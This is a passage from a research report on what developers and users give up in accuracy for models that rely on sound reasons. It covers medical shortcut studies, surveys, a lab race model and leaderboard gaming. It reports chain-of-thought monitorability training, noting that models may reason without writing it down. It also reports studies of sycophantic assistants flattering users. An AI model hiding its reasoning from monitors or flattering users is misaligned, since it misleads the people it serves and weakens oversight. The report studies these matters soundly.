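Monitorability training left the original model's accuracy about the same and raised the compressed model's, perhaps because the longer chains brought back some useful working. On one competition problem, the compressed model counted ten solutions to an equation that has nine in the permitted range and answered 150. After monitorability training, it counted nine and gave the correct answer, 149. The gain of 2.3 points on GPQA-Diamond is well within sampling error (the standard error is about three points). The large loss came from compression, which lowered accuracy on AIME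 by 19 points.

The results depended heavily on the training method. Without the limit on drift, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell to 27.4%, and the chains became harder to monitor and nearly four times as long as with the limit.

The recovery figures also call for caution. Simply rewarding longer chains was competitive in this experiment, so length alone may explain part of the effect, although rewarding length worked less well in the other settings Anwar and colleagues tried. The scores also seem to depend on the grading. A recovery of 56.3% implies a score of about 3.66, but an appendix gives 3.47 for what appears to be the same model.

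It is also unclear how far the training changed the model's real reasons. Anwar and colleagues tested whether any passage in a chain of thought shifted the probability of the final answer by at least ten percentage points. In the compressed model, 37.4% of chains contained such a passage before monitorability training and 41.9% afterwards. In the original model, the share rose from 41.9% to 45.5%. Both increases are within the margin of error, and more than half of the chains still had no such passage. Anwar and colleagues add that recent frontier models can do more without writing their reasoning down, which could make any accuracy trade-off measured on today's chains of thought out of date fairly soon.

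### Training on principles and training to refuse

A developer can also train a model on the principles behind the behaviour it wants. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. This is what one would expect if direct training taught the models something specific to the test, while training on advice taught them something more general.

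These results are about behaviour, so they do not settle how much such training reduces capability. To find out, a developer would have to give the model the same mathematics, science and coding tests before and after the training, with enough questions to detect a loss of a point or two.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also lower its reasoning accuracy, a loss researchers call the safety tax. This training protects against misuse, but a model that reliably refuses to help with a weapon may still solve ordinary problems by recalling memorized answers. Sound reasoning doesn't prevent misuse either, because a model that reasons well may still help with the weapon. A developer who trains for both and sees accuracy fall by three points cannot tell how much of the loss came from training for sound reasoning. Training two copies of the model, one with each method, would show how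 much of the loss each method causes.

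## Field evidence from hospitals and other deployments

In an experiment, researchers choose the share of unusual cases, but in deployment it depends on things like which scanners a hospital buys. Medicine has the best evidence on this, because researchers have often built a model on one hospital's records and tested it on another's. Most of these studies report AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for the skin photographs, on which guessing scores 0.5.

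### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

The pneumonia detector that learned to identify hospitals comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), a study of 158,323 chest X-rays. The researchers trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new images from those two sources and on images from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking the images by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the first test. The network's AUC was 0.931 on that test and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

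To isolate the effect, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two sources varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
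| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Balancing the sources removes the shortcut. Compared with the third row, balancing lowers AUC by 0.160 on familiar sources and raises it by 0.091 in Indiana. If we treat these as differences in error rate in the break-even formula, the balanced model is better only when more than 64% of cases come from new hospitals.

That figure is misleading, because most of the 0.160 is probably no loss to any patient. Knowing that an X-ray came from Mount Sinai helps to rank it against one from the NIH, but it doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai decide which patients there have pneumonia. The network that scored 0.931 on the two sources together scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images. Networks trained at just one of the two did about as well on their own patients (0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH). Buyers and regulators should ask for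 the accuracy at each hospital separately before they accept that sound reasons lower accuracy.

The gain in Indiana is also uncertain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, so the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. Still, all four unbalanced sets did worse there than the balanced one.

Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A model could therefore use the scanner as a clue to pneumonia, which could become misleading as soon as the hospital bought new equipment.

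### Shortcuts that pass an outside test

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams built detectors from two collections of X-rays, one with only infected patients and one with only uninfected patients. Any difference between the collections then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive images from journal figures and websites, and negative images from the NIH. The detector lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, and simpler networks did no better.

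One shortcut was the marker that labels the image's left or right side. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

Some of the performance that remained in Spain also came from a shortcut. Patients with and without COVID-19 were positioned differently in both collections, so the detector could use positioning in both places. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detector's performance came from signs of the disease. Good accuracy at a new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a detector relies on signs of disease.

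Some shortcuts may work at every hospital and still be dangerous. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that treats it. A detector that looks for tubes could do well on stored images from any hospital, then miss a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet. Similarly, if other hospitals also sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, their records would support the asthma rule. Cases where the rule fails would appear only when doctors began to act on its predictions, so past records might contain none.

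### How often conditions change

Models often lose accuracy when they move to a new hospital. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (2026) describes a review of 83 studies in which almost half of the externally tested models lost at least a moderate amount of accuracy, and nearly a quarter lost a lot. These figures measure how often accuracy drops noticeably after a move, not what share of cases are unusual. Shortcuts caused only some of the drops.

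The most closely watched example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Healthcare IT News) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital and missed two-thirds of sepsis patients while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

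One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a high score after the order is accurate but comes too late to help. Epic released a second version in 2022 to address this and other problems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Removing the problems evidently did not require losing accuracy here. But Epic had also changed the type of model and let each hospital tune it on its own records, so it is unclear from this comparison which change helped.

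Conditions can also change quickly within a hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version around the start of the pandemic. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the rise reflects sicker patients, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations.

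Accuracy can also remain stable for months. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. They checked its accuracy every week from March to August 2024 and found no decline.

Unusual cases therefore seem to arrive in bursts, when a model is moved to a new site or something disrupts the hospital. A developer who measures their share in a quiet half-year will probably underestimate the long-run average. None of these studies gives that average directly, so any single figure for it is a guess.

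### Whether corrections carry over to new hospitals

A developer who gives up accuracy to remove a shortcut usually expects the benefit to last when the model is deployed elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether it does for age, race and sex, which a network can infer from an X-ray and use as shortcuts. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks and six training methods. The methods included standard training, group DRO and DANN, which discourages a network from storing information about the patient's group. They then tested the networks on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

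The main measure was the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model misses disease. With standard training, the rates of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. In Boston, group DRO and DANN closed this gap with a similar AUC. But some other measures got worse, which a developer who reports only AUC would miss. When recognising healthy X-rays, the fairer networks had lower average precision, and the match between predicted and actual risk varied more between groups.

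The networks with the highest AUC in Boston also tended to have the highest AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of a task and a demographic attribute, the networks with the smallest fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race.

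A gap in error rates between women and men can open when a network is used at a new hospital. One network, trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays, wrongly cleared sick women and sick men there at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. A correction at Stanford could not have helped, because there was almost no gap there to correct.

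This uncertainty should make a developer less willing to give up accuracy for right-reasons training. In the earlier invented example, the training gained 25 points on unusual cases and broke even when they made up 3.8% of the total. If the gain appeared at only half of the new hospitals and was zero at the others, the average gain would be 12.5 points and the break-even share would rise to 7.4%. This is only an illustration, because a fairness gap can shrink without accuracy improving, for example if the model gets worse for the group it served better.

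The study also offers some support for examining a model's reasons as well as its results. Yang and colleagues tested several ways of choosing a network from the Boston data alone, across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. The networks that stored the least demographic information had smaller gaps at new sites than the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston. Of the six training methods, DANN did best. The results for race are less secure because only one outside collection recorded it. Demographic information is also sometimes a sound basis for a prediction, as sex is for breast cancer.

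### A case where a team gave up accuracy

The team on the pneumonia project with the asthma rule knowingly chose a less accurate model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's neural network had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, while logistic regression, a simpler method, had 0.77. In 100 random pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, logistic regression would put about nine more pairs in the wrong order than the neural network would. On a second set of records, the difference in AUC was only about 0.02. The team chose logistic regression because it considered the neural network too risky for real patients.

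The team worried that the neural network might contain other rules like the asthma rule that nobody had noticed. For example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more intensive care. The asthma rule alone did not decide the matter, because the team knew ways to fix it in the neural network. Logistic regression had learned the rule too, but there the team could see the weight on asthma and change it.

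So the team gave up accuracy to inspect a model's reasons, not to improve them through training. No hospital in these studies is on record as accepting a measured accuracy loss from right-reasons training itself.

Later work reduced the accuracy lost by using a model that doctors can inspect. Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set of records, which covered 14,199 patients, and used a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. A doctor can read each curve and redraw it. This model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a more complex method. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and the researchers suspected the same problem they had seen with asthma. The AUC of 0.858 was measured before anyone repaired the model, so it does not include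 any loss from deleting the asthma rule.

Whether the asthma rule needs deleting depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, argues that the unrepaired model suits health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to predict what will happen to patients under their usual care, and the rule is correct for that purpose.

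### What else a hospital can do

Retraining on local records is the most direct alternative. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026), which draws on the detection of tuberculosis and silicosis in former miners in Southern Africa, argues that imported systems predictably do worse when local patients differ from those in the training data. Local tuning may explain some of the improvement in Epic's second version, but Wong and colleagues could not test that version untuned because all four health systems had tuned it. Retraining also takes far more data than a small hospital could collect quickly. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 visits. A locally trained model can also learn local shortcuts, such as cues from the scanners at Mount Sinai, so its accuracy may drop when local conditions change.

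Even if a hospital doesn't retrain the model, it needs to test it on its own patients. To catch 60% of cases with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases.

Monitoring for changes is cheaper than retraining, but it detects a change only after it has begun. A rise in alerts is visible within days, though it does not show whether the alerts are wrong. Checking accuracy takes longer because the hospital has to wait for confirmed diagnoses. At Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Switching a model off limits the harm from false alarms but also ends any benefit from correct alerts.

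Abstaining has a similar drawback. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second version's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. Across the four health systems, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases developed in that period, so the model gave no usable warning for them. The study excluded these patients from its accuracy calculation. A model that abstains on difficult cases can therefore have high measured accuracy and still be little help to many of the patients who need it.

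A large hospital group that can retrain, monitor and switch off a model has less reason to accept an accuracy loss for right-reasons training. A small clinic often can't, so its patients depend more on what the developer built into the model. A developer that sells mainly to small clinics should therefore be willing to give up more accuracy than one that sells to large hospital groups.

### What observation cannot settle

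A drop in accuracy between hospitals could come from a shortcut, harder cases or different labels. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from patients too ill to leave the ward, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The automatic labelling at Mount Sinai also counted pneumonia when a radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility. The experiment with five patient mixes is more convincing because it varied only the mix.

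A sepsis model's measured accuracy depends on how a study defines sepsis and counts the model's scores. Researchers at the University of Michigan defined sepsis differently from Epic when they evaluated its model, and the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of them did not consider Epic's own analysis wrong. At Mass General Brigham, the same model had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions Dutta and colleagues used. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, got an AUC of 0.86 when they counted each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they counted every score. These differences are as large as many of the drops other studies found between hospitals.

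The published record is also a poor sample. A widely used model that fails makes a better paper than one that works as expected, so published studies may overstate how often models fail. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (October 2026) notes that tests at several outside hospitals are still uncommon, so many failures have probably gone unnoticed. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

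A hospital could avoid several of these problems by running a standard model and a right-reasons model on the same patients for a year or more, without showing doctors the predictions. The labels and definitions would also be the same for both models, so the hospital could directly measure the loss on usual cases and the gain on unusual ones. Such a trial would still miss harms like that of the asthma rule, which arise when doctors act on the predictions.

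## Surveys and choice experiments: what people would give up for sound reasons

No hospital in the field studies is on record as accepting an accuracy loss from right-reasons training, so we can't infer from real choices how much accuracy people would give up for it. Researchers have instead asked people what they would choose. Most of these studies offer people an explanation of a decision in exchange for lower accuracy, which is different from offering them a decision made for sound reasons. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded.

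### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the population, that hears expert witnesses and deliberates before it votes. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two 18-member juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, that each met for five days in February 2019. The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each use, they chose between a system that was 75% accurate with a full explanation, one that was 85% accurate with a partial explanation, and one that was 95% accurate with no explanation.

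| Use | 75%, full explanation | 85%, partial explanation | 95%, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

About three-quarters of the jurors would give up at least ten points of accuracy for an explanation in recruitment and criminal justice, but hardly any would in health care. They reasoned that accurate diagnoses save lives and accurate matches save kidneys, and that an explanation can come later. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner only needs to know the result. In recruitment, accuracy mattered less to jurors because they doubted that there was a single best candidate, and they thought a rejected applicant could learn from feedback. In criminal justice, they wanted offenders to be able to challenge a decision, and some doubted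 that a machine could judge who would reoffend.

The details are uncertain because there were only 36 jurors. On recruitment, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one. The witnesses also differed between scenarios. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke charity worker. In the others, they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruitment staff, but not from applicants or offenders.

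The main difficulty in using these results for pricing is that they concern large accuracy losses. A juror who refused to give up ten points on stroke diagnosis might well have given up one. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which the best opaque models beat the main transparent one by less than five points on average.

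### Surveys of the public

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven online studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. They first asked how important it was to be able to understand an AI's decisions, even if the AI performed accurately. On a scale from 1 to 5, representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons averaged 3.70 and 3.68. In an experiment with 84 people, the rating rose by 0.85 points (0.33 standard deviations) when the same kind of decision had higher stakes, and by 0.49 points (0.19 standard deviations) when it involved a scarce resource, such as a vaccine in short supply.

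In two further experiments, with 112 and 1,344 participants, people used a slider to choose between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The average answer in both was on the accuracy side, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. High stakes pushed people towards accuracy, although they had made explanations seem more important when people didn't have to give up accuracy to get them. The push towards accuracy was tiny, at 0.12 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.06 in the second.

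Nussberger and colleagues warn that their definition of accuracy mentioned "mistakes", which may have made accuracy more attractive. The slider also has no units. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless, so moving the slider away from that option is little evidence of whether someone would give up two points of accuracy.

*HIVE* (2021) had participants work with an image classifier that explained its predictions, then asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 points more accurate in low-risk settings, 8.2 in medium-risk settings and 10.9 in high-risk ones. Participants valued explanations more when the stakes were higher, the opposite of what the slider showed. This may be because the question treated the model with explanations as the one they already had, and people often demand more to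 give something up than they would offer to get it.

Averages also hide large differences between people. In a survey for *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020), at least 30% of respondents still preferred an interpretable model when its accuracy was a quarter lower than the other model's, for example 60% instead of 80%.

A dermatology survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues seems to contradict the juries. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 review, reports that explainability had a weight of 26.6% in patients' choices and diagnostic accuracy only 20.6%. This was a conjoint survey, in which people choose between options that differ in several features and researchers work out how much each feature matters. The weights depend on how much each feature varies across the options, so accuracy would count for less if it ranged from 90% to 95% than if it ranged from 60% to 95%.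 The weights alone therefore don't show how many points of accuracy patients would give up for explainability.

### Clinicians, developers and lenders

Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but it did not ask them to give up any accuracy. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews about AI that reads electrocardiograms. Most of these clinicians, by contrast, had no particular wish to understand how the algorithm reached its result, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed, but nobody can guarantee that for a model that relies on a shortcut. One clinician wanted to know less, because clinicians are already overwhelmed with information.

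The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), co-commissioned the juries and then discussed their findings with data scientists, executives, lawyers and data protection officers. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), these practitioners generally thought the jurors' demands were modest and achievable. Some said companies used technical difficulty as an excuse when the real obstacle was cost. If so, part of what companies give up to provide explanations is money, not accuracy. The data scientists added that an explanation should truthfully justify the decision, which is closer to sound reasons than anything the jurors voted on.

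US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse a loan, so their preference for explainable models may partly reflect the law. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), which draws on 20 interviews, treats compliance as a third consideration alongside accuracy and explainability.

Explanations can raise accuracy when a person makes the final decision. In a factory inspection task in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts scored 81.4% with an unexplained AI and 87.6% with an explained one. But the AI alone scored 95.6%, so on these cases people lowered accuracy with or without explanations, though by less with them.

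### Flattering answers and user ratings

People also reveal preferences when they rate an assistant they have just used. Language models often agree with users or praise them more than the facts justify, a tendency called sycophancy. A model can then use the user's opinion as a shortcut, which gives the right answer only when the user is right.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated their actions as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also became surer that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants mentioned objectivity about equally often when describing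 the two versions, so many apparently did not notice the flattery. In an experiment added to the published paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This made no significant difference to how flattery affected their judgement.

The unflattering version in the live experiment was instructed to find fault, so it was not a model of sound advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) offered a fairer choice in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, 54.6% of 500 people wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the flattering assistant scored no better than the neutral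 one for practical advice and new perspectives.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured both accuracy and approval. They compared GPT-5.4-mini's default behaviour with an "objective" version instructed to judge claims on their merits. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions contain no user opinion, the objective version scored 53.0% and the default 54.3%. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong view on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the objective version scored 81.9% and the default 59.6%. If we treat these as the usual and unusual cases, and errors matter equally in both, the objective version does as well as the default once users push a wrong view in about 5.5% of cases.

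In discussions of policy questions with 200 users, the objective version still scored 0.78 points lower than the default for respect on a five-point scale, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Two versions instructed to flatter scored no higher than the default, which was already quite flattering. A company that selects models by user ratings would therefore have a reason to trade accuracy for agreement.

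These users discussed matters of opinion, and the accuracy figures came from separate tests, so the users did not knowingly choose wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of a colder tone. If tone is the cause, a developer could keep the accuracy and make the model friendlier.

### Explanations, sound reasons and true accuracy

A model can be fully understandable and still rely on bad reasons, as the pneumonia models with the asthma rule did, and right-reasons training can leave a network as hard to understand as before. Such training would not provide the feedback that some jurors wanted for rejected applicants, though it might partly address other jurors' worries about bias. A patient who needs no explanation for a kidney match presumably still wants the match to depend on medical facts. The health care votes are therefore weak evidence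 that patients would refuse to give up accuracy for sound reasons.

Survey respondents also don't have to live with the choices they state. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, yet their own participants gave the more accurate assistant lower ratings. A hospital manager who tells an interviewer that sound reasons are worth five points of accuracy might decide differently when choosing a product.

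The juries also treated the stated accuracy as the true accuracy. The ICO acknowledges that the material left out information about robustness, and that the questions may have led jurors to see themselves as part of the majority who receive a correct decision. Some of the practitioners doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis.

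But information about robustness might not have changed the votes. If the 95% system dropped to 60% on unusual cases while the 85% system stayed at 85% on all cases, the first system would still make fewer errors unless more than 29% of cases were unusual. If the second system were 94% accurate instead, the threshold would be only 2.9%. With a ten-point gap, a juror who cared only about the number of errors had good reason to choose the system without explanations.

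### A better question

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes accuracy in a more useful way. In its conjoint survey, job seekers see pairs of hiring systems that differ in features such as who makes the decision, whether applicants get an explanation, and what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects, for example 10% or 30%. Respondents can therefore see which error matters and who suffers from it. A survey about right-reasons training would need two such rates, for instance one for applicants with ordinary careers and another for those with unusual ones.

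Numbers of people are probably easier to compare than percentages. Respondents could choose between two diagnostic systems for 10,000 patients, without knowing which group they would belong to:

| | Standard system | Right-reasons system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 9,800 usual patients | 490 | 686 |
| Errors among 200 unusual patients | 80 | 30 |

The right-reasons system loses two points of accuracy on usual patients, which adds 196 errors, and gains 25 points on unusual ones, which removes 50. Someone who chooses it because of these numbers must think that an error on an unusual patient is at least 3.9 times as bad as one on a usual patient. Researchers could find the point at which each person switches by varying the number of errors the system makes on usual patients, which is 686 here. A person who weighs all errors equally would switch at 540, a loss of about half a point.

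Researchers could use a second pair of systems to test whether people value sound reasons for their own sake. Both systems would make the same number of errors in each group, but only one would rely on signs of the disease. Researchers could then add errors to that system until respondents switched to the other. Respondents who accepted no extra errors would value sound reasons only for the mistakes they prevent.

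## Competition: leaderboards and the choices of leading labs

A company that releases a less accurate model can lose customers to a rival, a risk that survey respondents don't face when they ask for sound reasons. The break-even formula omits this loss because it counts only the harm from errors. For a lab competing for first place in a ranking, lost sales may be the largest cost of right-reasons training.

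### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) describes a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams.

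Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses a safety level of $s$, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth at most $s - \Delta$, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

$$(1-e)s \ge s - \Delta, \qquad \text{that is, as long as} \qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

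With complete enmity ($e = 1$), the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead. A lead of 0.1 means a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. If $e$ is 0.2, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In one example, two teams have complete enmity, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead, which averages one-third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%. A public leaderboard gives competing labs information about their own and each other's capabilities.

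Dropping a place on a leaderboard is much less serious than losing a winner-takes-all race, but the size of the lead matters in both. A lab far ahead of its rivals can accept an accuracy loss that would be too large for a lab in a close contest.

### When one point decides a ranking

Suppose two labs, A and B, share a market worth 100 units a month, with 60 going to the lab in first place on a popular leaderboard and 40 to the other. Lab A's model is 95% accurate with standard training and 94% accurate with right-reasons training. The leaderboard gives both labs' models the same 1,000 questions, so the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.7 points, as in the earlier calculation. How much revenue A loses by giving up the point depends on how accurate B's model is.

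| B's true accuracy | Chance that A comes first, standard training | Chance that A comes first, right-reasons training | A's expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.04 units |
| 93.5% | 98% | 76% | 4.4 |
| 94.5% | 76% | 24% | 10.5 |
| 95.5% | 24% | 2% | 4.4 |
| 97% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 0.04 |

The same accuracy loss costs A about 250 times as much in the closest contest as when B is far ahead or far behind. If right-reasons training also saves A 3 units a month in complaints and compensation, it pays for itself when B's accuracy is 92% or 97%, but not in the three cases between.

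B faces the same choice. Suppose its accuracy is 94.5% with standard training, and right-reasons training would likewise cost it one point and save it 3 units. The monthly earnings of A and B are then:

| | B uses standard training | B uses right-reasons training |
|---|---|---|
| A uses standard training | A 55, B 45 | A 60, B 43 |
| A uses right-reasons training | A 48, B 55 | A 58, B 48 |

Each lab earns more with standard training, whatever the other lab does. Yet both would earn 3 units more if they switched to right-reasons training together, because the gap between them would stay the same.

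Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat this as a collective action problem that companies can sometimes overcome. They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose little by cooperating alone, gain little by being the only one to defect, and all suffer if nobody cooperates.

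In the example, trust would not be enough. Even if A were certain that B would keep its promise to switch, A could earn 60 instead of 58 by breaking its own. A smaller prize would work better. If first place were worth only 5 units more than second, a lab would lose at most 2.6 units by giving up the point, and both labs would switch without any agreement. Customers could also reward a reputation for sound reasoning, but it would have to be worth about 8 units a month to make the switch worthwhile in the closest contest, and customers would need a way to tell which lab deserved it.

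The leaderboard's rules also affect A's expected loss. Suppose the leaderboard declared a tie, with each lab receiving 50, whenever the measured gap was below 1.4 points, roughly the margin of error. In the closest contest, A's expected loss would fall from 10.5 units to 1.9, so the training would be worthwhile. If B's accuracy were 93.5%, however, A's loss would rise slightly, from 4.4 units to 4.6, because A's lead would be just big enough to count as a win. Reporting ties therefore helps labs that are almost level but shifts some of the pressure to those just outside the margin.

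### Buying rank without a better model

Real labs can also gain rank in ways that have nothing to do with accuracy. Chatbot Arena became the best-known ranking of language models by asking the public to judge. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes give each model a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one beats the other:

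$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test several private variants of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To see how much chance could contribute, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Under the leaderboard's rating formula, a 17-point gap means that the higher-scoring model should beat the other 52.4% of the time, even though these two were identical.

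In the example with two labs, each model's score has a random error of about half a point. A lab that submitted 27 equally accurate variants and published the highest score would gain about one point on average from luck alone, as much as lab A loses from right-reasons training.

Singh and colleagues also found that companies had unequal access to the votes and prompts. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In one experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a test with similar prompts. They recommended that the Arena stop companies from withdrawing scores and limit the number of private variants. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that they were not treating a company unfairly just because another chose to submit more tests.

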